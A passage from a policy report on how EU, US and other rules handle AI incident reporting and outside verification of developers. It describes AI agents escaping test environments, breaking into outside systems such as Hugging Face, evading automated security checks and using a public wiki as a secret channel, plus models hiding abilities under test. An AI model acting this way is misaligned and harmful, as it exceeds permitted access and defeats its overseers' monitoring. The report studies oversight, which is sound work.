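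OpenAI then filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the Commission received it. The agents had stolen nothing and nobody had shown any measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that "we and the larger AI community do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. The company promised to share a voluntary framework within weeks.

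Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. Johnston wants legislators to expand those laws, because a voluntary framework binds only the companies that choose to follow it.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a duty to report near misses would be manageable if it covered only cases where a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system. Under that rule, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have produced six reportable runs, or about one in 23,500. The narrower duty would address the objection that regulators would receive too many reports to find the important ones, since models under test constantly try things that fail. The wiki case would need a slightly broader rule, because the objection there is to agents using an outside site as a secret channel.

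### When the clock starts

Every fixed deadline in the American and EU rules starts when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April but wasn't found until July, so no deadline started for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions either. A company that never reviews its test records can therefore avoid a deadline, though it may break the code's separate duty to keep track of incidents.

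It is also unclear whose awareness counts. One OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing. If the alert of 27 June had started the code's five-day reporting period, a report would have been due on 2 July, about a week before the agents began their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could fairly answer that its models had not yet seriously breached anyone else's systems, as the present definition requires. The best argument for covering near misses as well is that a report on 2 July could have led someone to stop the test.

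### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 only after these breaches, as Tech Policy Press explains. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them inadequate and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

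According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for incident reporting because a developer that can't follow what its models are doing will discover incidents late or not at all.

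Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the Commission as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, but a finding against them could lead to a fine.

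The Commission has been firmer about an earlier event in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. If that is the Commission's settled view, it must think the duty to report can cover models under test.

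### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The models were taking tests when they broke into other organisations' systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption applies.

On one reading, the Act did not cover the most important model. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and that the reporting duty in Article 55 covers only models on the market. OpenAI had not released the research model, so it had no clear duty to report what that model did. Other parts of the Act support this reading. Article 2(1), in the amended version that Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces, applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models", and the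 Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research before release.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, supports this reading because the risks that providers must assess include those from a model's "development". The preamble goes further, saying that a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115*).

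Other lawyers also think the Act can apply. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble gives some support too. It exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. A model that breaks into a company and copies personal data arguably fails the second condition.

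Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. This describes a planned trial much better than an escape, so the exclusion may not apply even though the models attacked real companies.

Neither side can rely on the text alone. The Commission's reading risks leaving the exemption covering almost nothing, while the narrow reading makes it hard to explain why Article 55 and the preamble mention development. The two readings can be reconciled if the duties cover the whole life of a model that reaches the market, including later internal tests, and the exemption covers models that never do. The Commission's case would then be strongest where the model was already on sale. OpenAI's first account distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from a "pre-release model",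 which suggests that Sol was already on sale. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as a research model, so the dates of those runs could matter a great deal.

The exemption may also depend on whether two models count as one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. If OpenAI's research model shared such a run with a released model, the exemption might not apply to it.

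According to Stanciuc's summary of the Bloomberg report, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That finding would rest on the part of Article 55 that expressly mentions development. The Commission may therefore not need to win the argument about reporting.

Whichever reading is correct, a rule that exempts tests before release leaves out the stage when developers learn what a model can do. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones, and asks the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents from such tests. The Commission could do so through guidance or the code without waiting for a court, though guidance can't extend the Act beyond its text.

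### The same facts under each rule

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Claude incidents | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful. If it counts, due by 4 August | Probably not | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force. Otherwise as in California, due by 23 July | Not yet in force; probably not | Not yet in force; probably not |
| EU Article 55 | Yes, if the exemption does not apply and the harm was serious enough | The same, with a stronger case for any model already released | Doubtful without measurable harm |
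| EU code | Yes, if the exemption does not apply. Due by 25 July | The same. Due by 29 July | No clear deadline |
| EU Article 73 | No, because the models were not high-risk systems | No | No |

The dates assume that OpenAI became aware on 20 July and Anthropic on 24 July. Both companies have signed the code. OpenAI told the Commission before its announcement on 21 July, so it met the five-day limit if an informal briefing counts as a report. If Anthropic told the Commission only on the morning of 30 July, it was a day late.

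Johnston is right that the parts of SB 53 that require injury or catastrophe do not cover the Hugging Face breach. The clause on deception is less clear. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that evading a security check is not deception. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public might never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

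SB 53 has no exemption for unreleased models, but hardly any event is serious enough to meet its definition of an incident. The EU's definition covers harms that are much more ordinary, but it may not apply while a model is still being tested.

### The hiring agent's bad week

Suppose that on 6 March 2028 a recruiter discovers that the hiring agent has been rejecting every applicant with a foreign degree for a week. In the EU, this could be indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin, or discrimination against workers from other member states. Either would breach EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the rejections would be a serious incident. As the agent's provider, the employer would have to report the incident to the national authority as soon as it had established a likely link to the agent, and no later than 21 March.

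The deadline could be much shorter. Article 73 allows only two days for a "widespread infringement", which can include a breach that harms people in at least two member states other than the one where the company is based. This employer recruits in several countries, so it might have to report by 8 March. The employer would be safest sending an incomplete report within two days and adding the details later.

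The model's developer may also have to report if its model has systemic risk and contributed to the rejections. Under the code, it would have 15 days from learning that its model was involved. It would probably find out only from the employer, so the employer should tell the developer straight away, and their contract should specify whom to contact.

If the rejections happened before 2 December 2027, or the agent was old enough to benefit from the grace period, Article 73 would not require a report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not require one whatever the date, because nobody died or was injured. EU and British data protection law would separately require a report within 72 hours if the cause was a security breach that put people's data at risk, such as hidden text in a CV that made the agent reveal other applicants' details.

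Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the applicants. They would learn of the mistake only if the employer wrote to them, the authority made the case public, or enough of them asked for an explanation and compared the answers.

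## Who checks what developers say

Companies write their own incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports. Four kinds of check can help show whether these accounts are true. In a *regulator's inspection*, officials use legal powers to obtain records or access to a model. In an *external evaluator's test*, people outside the company examine the model. OpenAI describes such tests as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. An *audit* compares a company's practices with a written standard. In an *employee's report*, someone inside the company describes what they have seen.

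Suppose a developer says that its monitoring software reviews everything its agents do inside the company.

| Check | How it could test the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's inspection | Officials compare the monitor's logs with the agents' logs | Officials must know which records to ask for |
| External evaluator's test | Testers make an agent misbehave and see whether the monitor flags it | The result covers only the cases they tried |
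| Audit | An auditor checks the monitor against a requirement, such as a limit on hours offline | Somebody has to write the requirement first |
| Employee's report | An engineer says the monitor was off for two weeks | The engineer may be mistaken or know about only one team |

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late to catch harm a model does inside the company, and reveals little about the company's procedures. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Hugging Face break-in supports it. OpenAI's models carried out that attack during development, so testing the finished model would have been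 too late to catch it.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its powers come in three steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, as Orrick (2024) explains. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a fine.
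2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

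JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* lists questioning company staff among the Commission's powers. But the law firm Orrick, writing two years earlier, says the Commission has no direct power under these rules to hold interviews or inspect premises, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority. It has that role when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. On Orrick's reading, officials could therefore inspect OpenAI's offices over a problem with ChatGPT, but might not be able to do so over a research model that OpenAI never released.

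The Commission has started by asking companies for information. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's incidents. Requests let a small office question many companies at once, but the answers are still the companies' own accounts. The threat of a fine makes a false answer riskier, but the Commission may need an evaluation under Article 92 to detect one.

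### Access by agreement

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In spring 2026 it held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about two models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, but had not gained access by May.

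LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

Legal power does not solve every problem those talks raised. LaCasse cites a report that officials in the AI Office considered it understaffed. Access to a model that can break into computer systems is also a security risk. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect that access, Regnier gave no specifics.

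The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The institute is a government body, but no statute lets it demand a model, so it tests by agreement with developers. In May the institute had access, while the Commission, still three months from gaining the power to compel it, did not. Developers may be more willing to agree to testing by a body that cannot fine them, but they can also refuse, and the institute cannot order them to fix what the tests find.

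The US centre at NIST also tests models by agreement. Chinese officials have more control through their filing system, and South Korea's science ministry can investigate suspected violations of the AI Basic Act. Japan's government can investigate too, but it can only give advice. Singapore has no general AI statute to enforce.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They have until 31 December 2026 to appoint outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so for up to a month the auditors may have no agreed standard to audit against.

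Even a standard may not help if companies describe their safety work too vaguely. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can do little with "we monitor our agents appropriately", but could check "our software reviews every action within ten minutes". Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing new evidence about the risks. That seems the better use of their time until companies make more precise claims.

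Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside audit. A large developer must say to what extent third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it could apparently comply by saying that none were. The EU's voluntary code is stricter and requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the signatories have searched for evaluators and found none.

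### What employees can report

An employee may know about a problem that no outsider would think to look for. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

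This protection probably would not cover an engineer who works on billing software and notices that a safety monitor is switched off. California's general whistleblower law might help, but only if the engineer reasonably believed the company was breaking the law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. According to JURIST, staff and users can also confidentially send the Commission tips about possible breaches.

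The directive protects people who report breaches of law, but lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers a model under test. An employee who reported a break-in during a test could therefore be wrong about the law, though the directive allows for such mistakes if they are reasonable. Location is a bigger difficulty, because an engineer in San Francisco could write to the Commission but probably could not use EU law to challenge a dismissal.

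### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer, with access to some of the same tools and records as its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei promised such evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made a similar promise. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published because they worried about trade secrets.

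Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, on 15 October. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Evaluator and company | Depth of access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require some redactions |
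| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including raw chains of thought | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
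| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal computations | Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms for Anthropic come partly from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Many of the terms for OpenAI come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about the access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is not comparable to an employee's.

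The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because it would cover a model like the one that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it could not include the behaviour in its public report.

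Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This gives employees who want to raise a concern in confidence a good reason to go elsewhere.

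Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an assessor from publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over the evidence. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

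Delaying publication of a report can be reasonable if it describes a security flaw that attackers could exploit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before they are published. Delaying a finding that a company has broken its own safety policy is harder to justify, because publishing it would not help an attacker.

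Money is less of a problem than it might seem, because some evaluators take no fee from the developers they assess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first embedded assessment but did receive free use of the models. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. The consultancy Accenture is the clearest case of financial dependence, because Anthropic pays it to evaluate Anthropic. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

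### Whether consent undermines independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, have legal authority, and the bank cannot make them leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has social ties to the people it examines, and depends on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

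METR's record shows that it can still criticise a company that has given it access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. That month, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside leading developers could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and none had the right to approve the report.

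The same report describes the concessions METR made. Each company could withdraw from the exercise without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information. METR contested redactions only when it had strong reasons to, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The report attributes some of these choices to METR's need for good working relationships with the companies.

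If companies can withdraw from an assessment without anyone knowing, the published report could badly mislead readers. Suppose ten companies join and three have serious problems. If two of those three withdraw, the report covers eight companies, one of which has a serious problem, so the rate appears to be 12.5% when it is really 30%. Apollo Research and Transluce announced their pilots near the start, so people would at least notice if a report never appeared.

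For METR's first embedded assessment, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot see it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

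METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say what kinds of evidence were missing, which is much better than a hidden redaction. But Cotra argues for publishing evidence so that outsiders can judge the evaluator as well as the company, and readers who cannot see most of the important evidence have to trust METR's judgement.

An evaluator that needs a company's consent can reach independent conclusions, but it doesn't fully control what it examines or whether it can come back. Its critical reports are strong evidence, since publishing them risks its future access. Its favourable reports deserve less weight, particularly if the company chose the questions. That difference in weight would be smaller if the evaluator had access for a fixed term that the company couldn't cut short after a bad report, or if its funding came from elsewhere.

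### Whether the EU should verify for itself

In November 2026, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties on developers depend on the developers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

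Computing power is a good place to start, because officials can check a claim with arithmetic:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × seconds

Suppose a provider declares that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to its records, it ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the total was about 1.04 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, but at 34% the total was about 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. To settle the question, an official would need the detailed training logs and someone who knew how to read them.

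Cost is the weakest objection to building this capacity. METR (2025) sought about $15 million for 2026, or $5 million for each of its three main workstreams. That is 3% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California treats a frontier developer as large. An EU team would also have to pay for computing power, which developers often give evaluators for free, but the total would still be small compared with the companies' revenue.

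Secrecy is a more serious concern. A government office that held copies of the most capable models would attract spies and thieves, and a leak could do more damage than the inspection prevented. Officials could avoid much of this risk by running their tests on the developer's premises, as embedded evaluators do, and taking away only the results. The Act already requires officials to keep what they learn confidential.

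Expertise is the hardest to obtain. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities, and developers can usually pay them more than a public body can. METR assists the European AI Office and also tests models for developers, so the Commission might check a company's claims with help from an organisation the company had itself invited to test its models. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, but it doesn't increase the number of experts. The UK's institute shows that a government can build a capable testing team, so the shortage is a reason to hire early and begin with the simpler checks.

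### Who would check the hiring agent

None of the embedded evaluators is looking for unfair hiring decisions. If the developer said its model treated foreign and domestic degrees alike, the employer would probably have to test that claim itself.

In the EU, providers of hiring systems will assess their own compliance with the high-risk rules, and no outsider will have to check an employer's hiring agent before it goes into use. A national authority can investigate later, but it may need a complaint to know which systems to examine.

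New York City does require an outside audit. Before an employer uses an automated tool to judge candidates for jobs in the city, an independent auditor must have checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

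If the hiring agent invites 30% of men and 24% of women to interview, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish a poor result and keep using the agent. The law also has no category for people with foreign degrees, so an audit might miss how the agent treats them if they were spread across several ethnic groups.

Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only some hiring tools and each employer decides whether its own tool is covered.

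A recruiter might notice the problem with foreign degrees long before an auditor did. SB 53 would not protect the recruiter, who doesn't work for a frontier developer. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive should protect a recruiter who reports that the agent breaks the high-risk rules, once those rules apply. The directive already covers breaches of data protection law, so a recruiter who knew that the agent was rejecting people without any human involvement could report that under it now.
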